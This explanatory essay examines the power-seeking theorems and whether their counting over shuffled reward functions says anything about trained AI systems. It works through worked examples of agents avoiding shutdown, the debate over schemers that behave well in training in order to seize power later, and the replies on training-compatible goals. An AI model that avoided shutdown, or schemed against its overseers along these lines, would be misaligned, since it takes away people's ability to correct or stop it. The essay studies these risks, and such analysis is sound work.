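# Do power-seeking theorems count over the wrong space of possible goals?

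## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to run a factory both do better if nobody switches them off and if they have more money and computing power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for a version of this thesis in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its best-known statement in 2012. If it is true, almost any goal, hostile or not, could bring an AI system into conflict with people over resources or its own off switch. Sceptics such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador have answered that such fears project human drives onto machines.

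Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's statement combines. The first is that certain means would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. The second claim needs further argument, because agents usually have several goals and might not sacrifice the rest for one.

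The case for instrumental convergence was informal for years, until *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave a mathematical version. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, and often to avoid shutdown. How much this bears on real AI systems depends on what is counted in "most goals."

### The model

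The theorems are set in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, tries actions and receives numerical rewards. The standard model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is the whole screen at one moment, and the actions are the directions in which the player can move. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the probabilities depend only on that state and the chosen action, not on earlier history.

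A reward function $R$ gives each state a number. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. Later rewards count for less: a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the weight of a reward once for every step of delay, so that at $\gamma = 1/2$ a reward two steps away has a quarter of its full weight. The value of following a policy from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum

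$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots\right],\qquad s_0=s.$$

An optimal policy achieves the largest possible value, $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$, from every state $s$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, any fixed number of early steps matters less and less, and the long-run average reward per step comes to dominate.

Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transition probabilities fixed and vary the reward function, so a reward function represents a goal in these proofs. In training, a reward function is instead the signal that an algorithm uses to adjust the system.

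### Power as average success

In everyday speech a person with money or freedom of movement has power because these help with almost anything the person might want. The formal definition follows that thought. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. The power of a state is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

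This quantity is calculated by averaging over reward functions $R$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. For each one, we take the best value an agent could get starting from $s$ and subtract $R(s)$, because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. The fraction in front rescales the result. The remaining rewards have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by the inverse turns their sum into a weighted average reward per step. Without the fraction, the total would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

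Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can step into any of $n$ permanent states has power $n/(n+1)$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws. That is 2/3 for two states and 3/4 for three.

One action seeks more power than another when it leads, on average, to states with more power. Power-seeking is therefore a comparison between actions, and an agent can gain power at one step and give it up at the next. The definition does not refer to other agents, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when policies that seek power in this sense take it from others.

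Power depends heavily on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its weight on the reward function that gives 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to everything else, then the shutdown state has the most power. Claiming that staying on gives an agent more power than shutdown therefore requires a way to talk about many distributions at once.

### Orbits, "most" and the two results

The theorems use orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by shuffling its values among the states. The orbit of a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions is the set of all distributions $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$ you can get by applying a single shuffle $\phi$ to every reward function in $\mathcal{D}$.

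Now let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on $\mathcal{D}$, for instance the power of two states. Turner and colleagues write $f_1(\mathcal{D})\geq_{\text{most}} f_2(\mathcal{D})$ when, for every $\mathcal{D}$ under consideration,

$$\#\{\mathcal{D}'\text{ in the orbit of }\mathcal{D}: f_1(\mathcal{D}')>f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\;\geq\;\#\{\mathcal{D}'\text{ in the orbit of }\mathcal{D}: f_1(\mathcal{D}')<f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}.$$

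This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, since an even split is enough. Some restatements of the formula mistakenly use a strict inequality. But the definition is stronger in another way, because it has to hold in every orbit, so the tendency doesn't reverse in any family of goals that is closed under shuffling.

The theorems also need a precise sense of "more options". A policy followed from $s$ spends a certain amount of discounted time in each state, and the list of those amounts is its visit distribution. Let $F(s)$ be the set of all visit distributions available from $s$. State $s$ offers at least as many options as $s'$ when $F(s)$ contains a relabelled copy of $F(s')$. That is, there is a shuffle $\phi$ that swaps some pairs of states, leaves the others alone, and turns each visit distribution available from $s'$ into one available from $s$. This is the environmental symmetry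 that the proofs require. (For the result on power, the copy may leave out visit distributions that are never uniquely best under any reward function.)

**States with more options have more power.** If $F(s)$ contains such a copy of $F(s')$, then for every discount rate

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma).$$

The paper's running example has two small regions. In the left one, the agent can stay put or alternate between its state and a neighbouring one. In the right one, it can also move to the neighbour and stay there. With rewards drawn uniformly, the right-hand state has power 2/3 at every discount rate, while the left-hand state's power falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1.

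**Preserving options tends to be optimal.** Let $P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ be the probability that action $a$ is optimal in state $s$ when the reward function comes from $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose that the futures open after $a$ contain a relabelled copy of the futures open after $a'$, and that from $s$ the agent can enter the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them (or an action with identical effects) in $s$. Then for every discount rate

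$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma).$$

The proof pairs each reward function $R$ that makes $a'$ strictly better with the shuffled function $\phi\cdot R$, which makes $a$ strictly better because the shuffle moves the high rewards into the copy. Different reward functions have different partners, so those favouring $a'$ cannot outnumber those favouring $a$.

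Turner and colleagues concede that these symmetries are hard to satisfy. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, they prove a looser version of the result that depends only on where an agent can end up, not on how it gets there. It implies that such agents tend not to settle in any given state when there are others where they could stay for good. Models often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so optimal policies under average reward tend to avoid it. They also tend to avoid immediate death in Pac-Man, where colliding with a ghost leads to one frozen screen and surviving leads to thousands of possible long-run outcomes.

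### A choice between shutdown and staying on

A small example illustrates the count. An agent can either shut down and remain in the state Off forever, or stay on and then choose among three permanent outcomes, A, B and C. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so only the rewards of these four final states matter.

Any four different numbers can be assigned to Off, A, B and C in $4! = 24$ ways. Shutdown is best only when Off gets the largest number, which happens in $3! = 6$ of these assignments. In the other 18, A, B or C has the largest number, so staying on is best. These counts are the same whether the four numbers are close together or far apart.

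The pairing argument gives the same answer. In each of the 6 assignments that favour shutdown, swapping Off's reward with that of A, B or C produces an assignment that favours staying on. Three swaps for each of the 6 assignments give 18 that favour staying on. Turner generalised this in a follow-up post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If staying on offers $n$ separate copies of whatever shutdown offers, then staying on is optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of every orbit. If staying on can lead to a million permanent outcomes, at most one shuffle in 1,000,001 would favour shutdown, though the figure depends on how finely the modeller divides the future into states.

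This result depends partly on using the long-run average. Off is one step away, while A, B and C are two steps away, so for a discounting agent the futures after staying on do not contain an exact copy of the future after shutdown. The theorem for all discount rates therefore does not apply. An agent that cares only about the next step compares Off with the intermediate state "on", and if rewards are drawn independently, it is equally likely to prefer either. Adding a "shutting down" state before Off restores the symmetry.

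### What the theorems assume about likelihood

The theorems hold for any probability distribution over reward functions, including one that puts all its weight on a single function. They are often misread as assuming that all reward functions are equally likely.

Suppose an engineer is certain that the agent's reward function gives 1 to Off and 0 to A, B and C. Under that distribution, shutdown is optimal with probability 1. If the shuffles move rewards only among these four states, the orbit has four members, one for each state that could have the reward of 1. Staying on is optimal in three of them, so the theorem holds even though the engineer's agent shuts down.

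At the other extreme, suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution. Shuffling rewards among states then leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. In this case the theorem becomes an ordinary statement of probability, that staying on is at least as likely to be optimal as shutdown. An earlier version of the paper covered only distributions of this sort, which may be the source of the misreading.

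The theorems do use equal weighting in one place, the word "most", because each member of an orbit counts once. Turner and colleagues say so in a footnote and add that some members may be more likely than others in practice. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that members of the orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. When a reader of *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* raised the assumption of equal probability, Turner replied that he was not trying to make claims about which variants people were likely to specify.

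To make a forecast from the theorem, one must also assume that the distribution over goals that training produces resembles a typical member of its orbit, the set of its shuffled versions. Nothing in the proofs supports that assumption. The theorem allows for untypical members, and a training method that reliably produced agents content to be off would correspond to one of them.

### Where power and optimality come apart

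Optimal policies can fail to seek power, even though power is the ability to do well. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which an agent can go north or northeast. From the northern state it can still reach every long-run outcome that the northeastern state offers, plus one more. With uniformly drawn rewards and $\gamma = 1$, the northern state has power 3/4 and the northeastern state has power 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for northeast, because going north is a detour for most reward functions.

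The two measures can disagree because power is an average of how well an agent could do, while the probability of optimality is how often an action is best. An option that is rarely best, but enormously good when it is, raises the average a lot while barely changing the frequency. Turner compares this to the difference between a mean and a median. The link between power and optimal action therefore has to be proved. The proof needs the symmetry conditions, and the link fails in some environments without them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds another limit in a different formal setting, finite decision trees with utilities on the final outcomes. In that setting, power does not give a complete ranking of the options an agent might face.

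All of these proofs start from a reward function and consider the best policy for it, with no learning algorithm or training data. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. They present the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources as a conjecture. A 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli drops the requirement of optimality but still counts over shuffled parameters. The theorems also don't describe any particular agent. As Thorstad points out, an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them, so we can learn about that agent from the shuffles only if it could easily have ended up with one of them instead.

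## The objection that training does not pick goals at random

Turner himself came to think that training breaks the link between the shuffled goals and any actual system. In 2022 he published an essay arguing that reward is not what trained agents optimise. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the 2019 post that had introduced the theorems to readers of the forum LessWrong. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, though he credited the 2022 sequel with a more realistic treatment of reward functions. In a footnote to a March 2024 essay, he described both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments".

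The 2024 essay is his best-known statement on the subject, but it is mainly about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. It mentions the theorems only briefly, in that footnote and in a remark that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving them. His case against the theorems is spread over his other posts and comments, including a 2023 exchange with the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. He makes two complaints that are easy to confuse, one about what a reward function does in training and the other about which goals training tends to produce.

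### Reward as a training signal

Textbooks often say that reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise reward. Turner's 2022 essay asks what the algorithms do with the number. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods for training a neural network this way, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and goes on to collect a total reward $G$. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, by

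$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction of change that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed step size. The reward sets how far the parameters move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. Newer methods such as PPO replace $G$ with an estimate of how much better the action was than expected, but that estimate still scales an update. The equation doesn't require the network to represent reward or to have it as a goal.

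Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. On Turner's account, each press strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may end up caring about tidy rooms and not about the button. Training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward.

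Turner had earlier defended studying optimal policies by arguing that some learning algorithms provably converge to them. Those proofs cover simple algorithms that keep a table of values and try every action repeatedly, and a robot that explored the real world that way would soon destroy itself.

This complaint has limits. Turner later restricted the essay to methods like REINFORCE and PPO, which don't plan with a model of the environment. Critics pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through future moves and, given enough search, does find the moves that maximise its reward. Turner disputes that example because most of AlphaZero's strength comes from a learned evaluation of positions. In 2025 he also conceded he had overlooked that language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already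 have. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake.

Even if Turner is right about reward, the theorems can still be useful if they are reinterpreted. The mathematics is the same whatever $R$ stands for, so $R$ could represent a goal inside the trained system instead of the signal used to train it. Turner suggested this reading himself when he conceded that he had made a serious error in ignoring Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had told him early on that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. He wrote that the theorems still have interesting implications for internal goals that a system uses to plan.

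### An uneven draw

On that reading, the answer depends on which internal goals training produces, a problem Ngo had also raised. He asked Turner to imagine that neural networks readily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan for consequences. Agents trained on almost any reward function would then do well without seeking power, no matter how many reward functions have power-seeking optimal policies. Ngo was describing an inductive bias, a training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

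In the earlier choice between shutting down (Off) and staying on for one of three outcomes (A, B or C), 75% of systems would avoid shutdown if training picked evenly among the 24 ways to assign the rewards. A bias in training could change that share substantially.

Suppose training makes Off the top-valued outcome in 90% of systems. Then only 10% avoid shutdown, even though the count is still 18 to 6. The theorem also still holds, as it did for the engineer who was certain that the agent's reward function favoured Off.

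Training could equally be biased towards avoiding shutdown. If a training method made only 1% of systems rank Off highest, the other 99% would avoid shutdown, far more than under the even draw. The objection therefore removes a reason to think trained systems are dangerous, without giving any reason to think they are safe. Settling that question requires evidence about training. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad reaches a similarly sceptical view of the theorems through five separate challenges.

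### Schemers and the overfitting parody

People have argued hardest about this kind of inference in the dispute over schemers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the standard argument in a 2023 report. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the current training episode, because whatever the goal is, scoring well now protects the system's chance to act later. In this sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

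Carlsmith calls this the strict version and does not rely on it. He prefers a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so we should give the possibility real weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on problems it has not seen, whereas a network that overfits (fits its training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on those problems. More possible networks therefore overfit than do well on new problems, so we should expect training to select one that overfits.

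Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are $10{,}000^2$, or 100 million, possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, which gives

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

possible functions from problems to answers. The training set had 992 problems. Requiring the right answer on all of them still leaves about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions. A function drawn evenly from these gets each unseen problem right with probability 1/19,999, so the share that get more than half of them right is roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

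Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded a network for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new data, and many had parameters close to those of networks that generalise well. Ordinary training does not arrive at these bad solutions. Wider networks can represent more bad functions, but they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

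Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour one. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make them to land evenly on six faces. It fails if we apply it to every orientation a die could have, since dice almost never come to rest on a corner. The rule also gives any event a probability of one half if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

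Some philosophers defend a restricted version of the principle. Michael Huemer, for example, would apply it only to the variables that explain the others. This could save the argument for schemers if a system's goal were a distinct internal part that explains its behaviour, separate from a general planning engine that could pursue any goal. Belrose and Pope reject this view of goals. They argue that keeping an engine general enough for every goal takes a lot of resources, and that networks trained for a task usually do better by specialising. They regard talk of goals as a way to summarise patterns of behaviour.

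Even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any wider sense. In one example, a language model proposes surgical plans for a hospital, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With an enormous number of proposals, the chosen plan would probably be an odd one that fools the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital.

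This part of their critique is open to dispute. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals explain a good deal of human behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. The alignment researcher John Wentworth added that one could just as well reduce goals to internal mechanisms as to behaviour, and that evolution shaped whole organisms yet produced very modular ones. In people, at least, something goal-like helps produce behaviour.

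### How far the parallel reaches

The power-seeking theorems resemble the overfitting argument up to a point. Nearly all functions that fit the 992 training problems fail on the rest, and the success of real networks does not refute this. The mistake is to infer that the trained network will probably fail too. Likewise, nothing we learn about training could overturn the 18-to-6 count. Turner's phrase "irrelevant counting arguments" fits the use of the theorems to forecast what trained systems will do, but it is misleading as a description of the proofs, which are not about what training selects.

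Several of the criticisms apply directly to anyone who does make the forecast. The count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If A, B and C become a single outcome called "on", the majority for staying on drops from three to one to an even split. The theorems also assume a goal slot, because one can shuffle $R$ at will and the agent still plans perfectly for whatever results. The orbits are less selective than the set in Carlsmith's argument, which includes only systems that score well in training, because they also contain goals that training would have eliminated immediately.

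The parallel with overfitting is weakest on the evidence. Researchers have trained many networks and checked them on new data, so they know that training favours functions that generalise. They have no comparable record of the goals that advanced systems acquire. The overfitting case shows that counting possible outcomes can be a very poor guide to which ones training produces, but it doesn't show whether training favours power-seeking goals or disfavours them.

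### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, commented on Belrose and Pope's essay that they had counted the wrong things. Many parameter settings can implement the same function, and some functions have far more implementations than others. He wrote that a sound argument would count parameter settings or programs, and would predict that networks generalise.

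His illustration uses endless strings of random bits, which a computer runs as programs. If the first $n$ bits specify a complete program, the later bits make no difference, so that program takes up a share $2^{-n}$ of all strings. Suppose a program that draws a straight line through some data needs $n$ bits, while the core logic for memorising the points needs $2n$. All the memorising programs together, however they fill in the unseen points, then take up a share $2^{-2n}$. With $n=10$, the memorising programs take up about one string in a million, compared with one in 1,024 for the straight-line program.

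Hubinger then applies the same count to schemers. Let $a$ be the number of bits needed to specify the simplest aligned objective, $l$ the number needed to make an objective long-term, and $b$ the number needed to fill in a particular long-term objective. Any long-term objective will do for a schemer, so schemers as a group take up $2^{-l}$ of the space, against $2^{-a}$ for aligned systems. With the invented values $a=20$, $l=15$ and $b=10$, the simplest schemer needs 25 bits, 5 more than the simplest aligned system, yet schemers as a group take up 32 times as much of the space as aligned systems.

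The conclusion depends on $l$ being smaller than $a$, which Hubinger assumes without measuring it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the model also allows only one kind of non-scheming objective, when many close stand-ins for reward might do equally well in training. Belrose objected that favouring short programs is a substantive assumption, and that nobody has shown that neural networks favour them. Hubinger agreed that the aim should be to count over network parameters, and that we don't yet understand them well enough to do it. Turner concluded that nobody has a valid counting argument yet, because nobody can carry out the valid count.

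Belrose also asked Hubinger whether the argument from instrumental convergence to disaster fails for the same reason. Hubinger answered that a valid version exists, but that it too must count algorithms instead of functions. The theorems as proved count shuffled reward functions instead, and their pairing argument carries over to programs only in a weakened form. If a short program computes a reward function that favours Off, one can append an instruction to swap Off's reward with that of another state. But naming one state out of a million takes about 20 bits, which cuts the longer program's share of the strings by a factor of about a million. A million outcomes therefore no longer guarantee the million-to-one majority they would give in an orbit.

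### What to believe before the evidence is in

Carlsmith's own reply makes a more modest claim. Suppose all we know is that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to give substantial probability to his having eaten at a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob recently chose to play golf, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but that is little evidence about where he ate.

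Carlsmith treats the success of neural networks at generalising like the golf example. It is evidence against schemers only if one can name the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but some people argue that schemers have simpler goals. Belrose and Pope offer a few reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees its chance. Carlsmith finds this line of argument more promising, and grants that good evidence about inductive bias would quickly outweigh any counting argument. The restaurant case supports his hazy counting argument, but it justifies little more than taking scheming seriously, not a confident forecast. The overfitting parody also does not justify the probability of 0.1% or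 less that Belrose and Pope give to scheming arising spontaneously.

A commenter doubted the parody for a different reason. Overfitting was a real problem until researchers developed methods to control it, so their success doesn't show that it was foolish to expect overfitting. This objection has some force, although it is hard to explain the good performance of very wide networks by precautions alone. The two problems also differ in practice, because researchers could detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples, but a schemer that recognises a test has a strong incentive to pass it.

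The argument resumed on LessWrong in May 2026, with a post built around Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone describes the process that produces the chord, and the post's author held that "a random goal" likewise has no definite meaning until someone describes the process that produces the goal.

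One reader answered that friendly goals will be rare under almost any natural probability distribution over goals, unless someone deliberately builds them in. The author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction produce one with legs, yet clever animals with legs are common because evolution favoured them. The author allowed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but said this evidence weakens the further the arguments are from how systems are actually trained. The reader agreed that a count gives only a starting point and that the goals a system ends up with depend almost entirely on the details of training. It is fair to hold the power-seeking theorems to the same standard, which is hard for them to meet because their proofs do not model training.

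### Training for agency

Summaries of Turner's 2024 argument often omit that it covers only systems made by pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text, followed by light reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of its answers steer its behaviour. He found it implausible that scaling up this method would produce a schemer. He explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous, and he also worried that people would turn models into agents and set them to work on large projects.

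In the comments, Greenblatt asked about a different way of training a system, using very long reinforcement learning on tasks with measurable outcomes until it learns to pursue goals across many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he wrote, but it was still not obvious to him that disaster would follow by default. Greenblatt doubted that "light" described the training of even the leading models of early 2024, which he thought probably included a fair amount of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming.

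Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the long chains of reasoning that models write before they answer, and they train models to complete extended tasks as agents. Turner's reassurance about pretraining and light feedback therefore covers much less of what the leading companies build in 2026 than it did when he wrote it.

Training for agency does not sample goals evenly either. An agent that shut itself down at the start of every task would get no reward, so training would select against any goal that made it do so. If agents trained this way do resist shutdown, their training tasks may explain it better than the number of ways to permute a reward function.

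## The reply that counts only goals consistent with training

The 2021 theorems have two obvious weaknesses as a guide to trained systems. They assume that agents act optimally, and they count goals that training would have ruled out. Before Turner's 2024 essay, one paper tried to repair the first weakness and another tried to repair the second.

### Retargetable decisions

In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the pairing argument never needed optimality. It needs only that swapping some rewards can switch the agent's choice. Let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that a decision rule picks an outcome from the set $A$ when its goal parameters, such as a list of rewards, are $\theta$. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a single shuffle $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

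$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\;p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

Suppose $n$ shuffles have this property and different shuffles never lead to the same parameters. Then, by the same pairing as before, every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $B$ as settings that favour $A$.

The result also covers agents that do not always pick the best outcome. In the earlier choice between Off and the three outcomes A, B and C, an agent that always picks the worst outcome stays on in 18 of the 24 assignments, as often as one that picks the best, because Off has the lowest reward in only 6. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes that are good enough. If two of the four outcomes pass its threshold, it certainly stays on in 12 assignments and is equally likely to stay on or shut down in the other 12, so no assignment favours shutdown.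 The result covers any rule that depends only on the expected utility of the options, including Boltzmann rationality, which sometimes chooses worse options but chooses better ones with exponentially higher probability. It does not cover a rule that picks the same outcome whatever its parameters are, or a system that only imitates people.

The agent must also be able to steer towards outcomes. A player who presses buttons at random in Pac-Man soon dies, but one who picks a final screen at random and knows how to reach it usually has to survive first. Turner and Tadepalli apply this distinction to agents trained on Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring rooms and collecting items. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward for items will get it out. Another algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. If it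 trains a player to stay in the first room with a key, the key must carry a larger reward than the sword, and swapping the two rewards produces a player that goes for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget in this way, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

For trained agents, $\theta$ can be the reward function a developer uses in training, so the argument doesn't require the agent to want reward, which is an improvement on the 2021 paper. But developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling them, and the theorem still counts over orbits, as Clark notes in *The Veto Variable* (2026). Turner wrote in 2023 that the newer paper, unlike the 2021 one, "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents", but he later dismissed both.

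### A count restricted by training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the other weakness. They accept that an agent may not pursue its training reward and that training shapes the goal it does pursue. They ask what the theorem implies about the goals consistent with training.

The reply divides the states of the environment into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if the trained agent's action in every visited state is the best one according to that function. The set includes the training reward, if the agent learned to maximise it, and any other reward function that would have produced the same behaviour.

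Suppose the trained agent faces a situation it has never met. One action shuts it down, which ends the episode and gives the reward of the shutdown state once. The other actions keep it running, and it can then return to some states again and again. Let $X$ be such a state and let $V$ be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to it. As the discount rate $\gamma$ approaches 1, $V$ grows without limit. The proof assumes the agent is patient enough that $V>1$.

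Suppose that shutdown is optimal under some training-compatible goal $r$. Every reward is zero or more, so going to $X$ repeatedly is worth at least $V\,r(X)$ (leaving out a factor of $\gamma$ that both options share). Therefore

$$r(\text{Off})\;\geq\;V\,r(X)\;\geq\;r(X).$$

After the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth only $r(X)$, while going to $X$ is worth at least $V\,r(\text{Off})$, which is larger. The agent therefore stays on unless all these rewards are zero. It visited neither state in training, so according to Krakovna and Kramar the swap leaves its training behaviour optimal and the new goal is still in the set. If there are $n$ states like $X$, the pairing argument implies that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals avoid shutdown.

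For $n=3$, let the agent step directly into A, B or C and stay there, with $\gamma=0.9$. The discounted number of visits is $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. If the rewards are 12 for Off, 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, shutdown is worth 12 and the best alternative is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the rewards of Off and A makes A worth 120 and shutdown worth 1, and swapping Off's reward with B's or C's has a similar effect. In this orbit, 18 of the 24 goals avoid shutdown, which is the guaranteed three quarters. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, all 24 avoid it, because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.

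### How much the assumptions carry

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. Some are much more serious than others.

**Nonnegative rewards.** If the four rewards in the example are changed to −1, −2, −3 and −4, the agent loses at most 4 by shutting down and at least 10 by remaining in even the best of the other states, so shutdown is optimal under all 24 goals. Negative rewards are common in practice, since designers often deduct reward for each step to make an agent hurry. For instance, Brown and Young (2026) deducted 0.1 per step in the mazes they used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. An agent trained this way might well learn a goal that gives negative reward for continuing.

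**A high discount rate** is easier to accept for agents that plan ahead. If the agent needs $k$ steps to reach a state where it can stay, then $V=\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. Only states one step away qualify at $\gamma=0.5$, but states up to 22 steps away qualify at $\gamma=0.9$, and up to 459 steps away at $\gamma=0.99$. A higher discount rate therefore raises both $n$ and the guaranteed majority.

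The proof assumes that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Krakovna thought that future work could weaken this assumption, and it seems possible to do so by counting only unfamiliar states in $n$. A harder problem arises if the agent could have reached a state $X$ during training but never went there. A swap that puts a huge reward on $X$ would then make its training behaviour suboptimal, so the new goal would no longer be in the set of goals consistent with training. The new goal stays in the set only if the agent could not have reached the states involved in the swap during training, or if their rewards are too small to have made going there better than what it did.

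The shutdown state must also be absent from training. This condition appears in the paper's definition of the setting but not in its closing list of assumptions. Suppose developers had shut the agent down during training and rewarded it for cooperating. Compatible goals would then have to make cooperation optimal in those cases, which would restrict the reward for Off, so that reward could no longer be swapped freely. If training fixed the reward for Off at 12 and no new state could be worth more than 1, the agent in the example would always shut down, but if new states could be worth 100, it often would not. The bound of $n/(n+1)$ would no longer apply, and how often the agent shuts down would depend on how large the rewards of new states tend to be.

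A modeller could keep the assumption by treating shutdown in a new situation as a new state, even if the agent had been shut down many times before. But then the modeller would be counting goals as if that experience were irrelevant to the new case, when its purpose was to teach the agent how to behave in such cases.

The paper assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it uniformly from the compatible set. Strictly speaking, no uniform draw exists, because multiplying all the rewards in a goal by any positive number leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the set has no upper limit. But the bound requires only that a goal and its swapped versions be equally likely, meaning that nothing the agent learned in training makes one unvisited state more attractive to it than another. Clark comments that the paper moves the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility without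 removing it. Most of that idealisation is now in the assumption of an even draw, which experiments can test.

### The mouse in the maze

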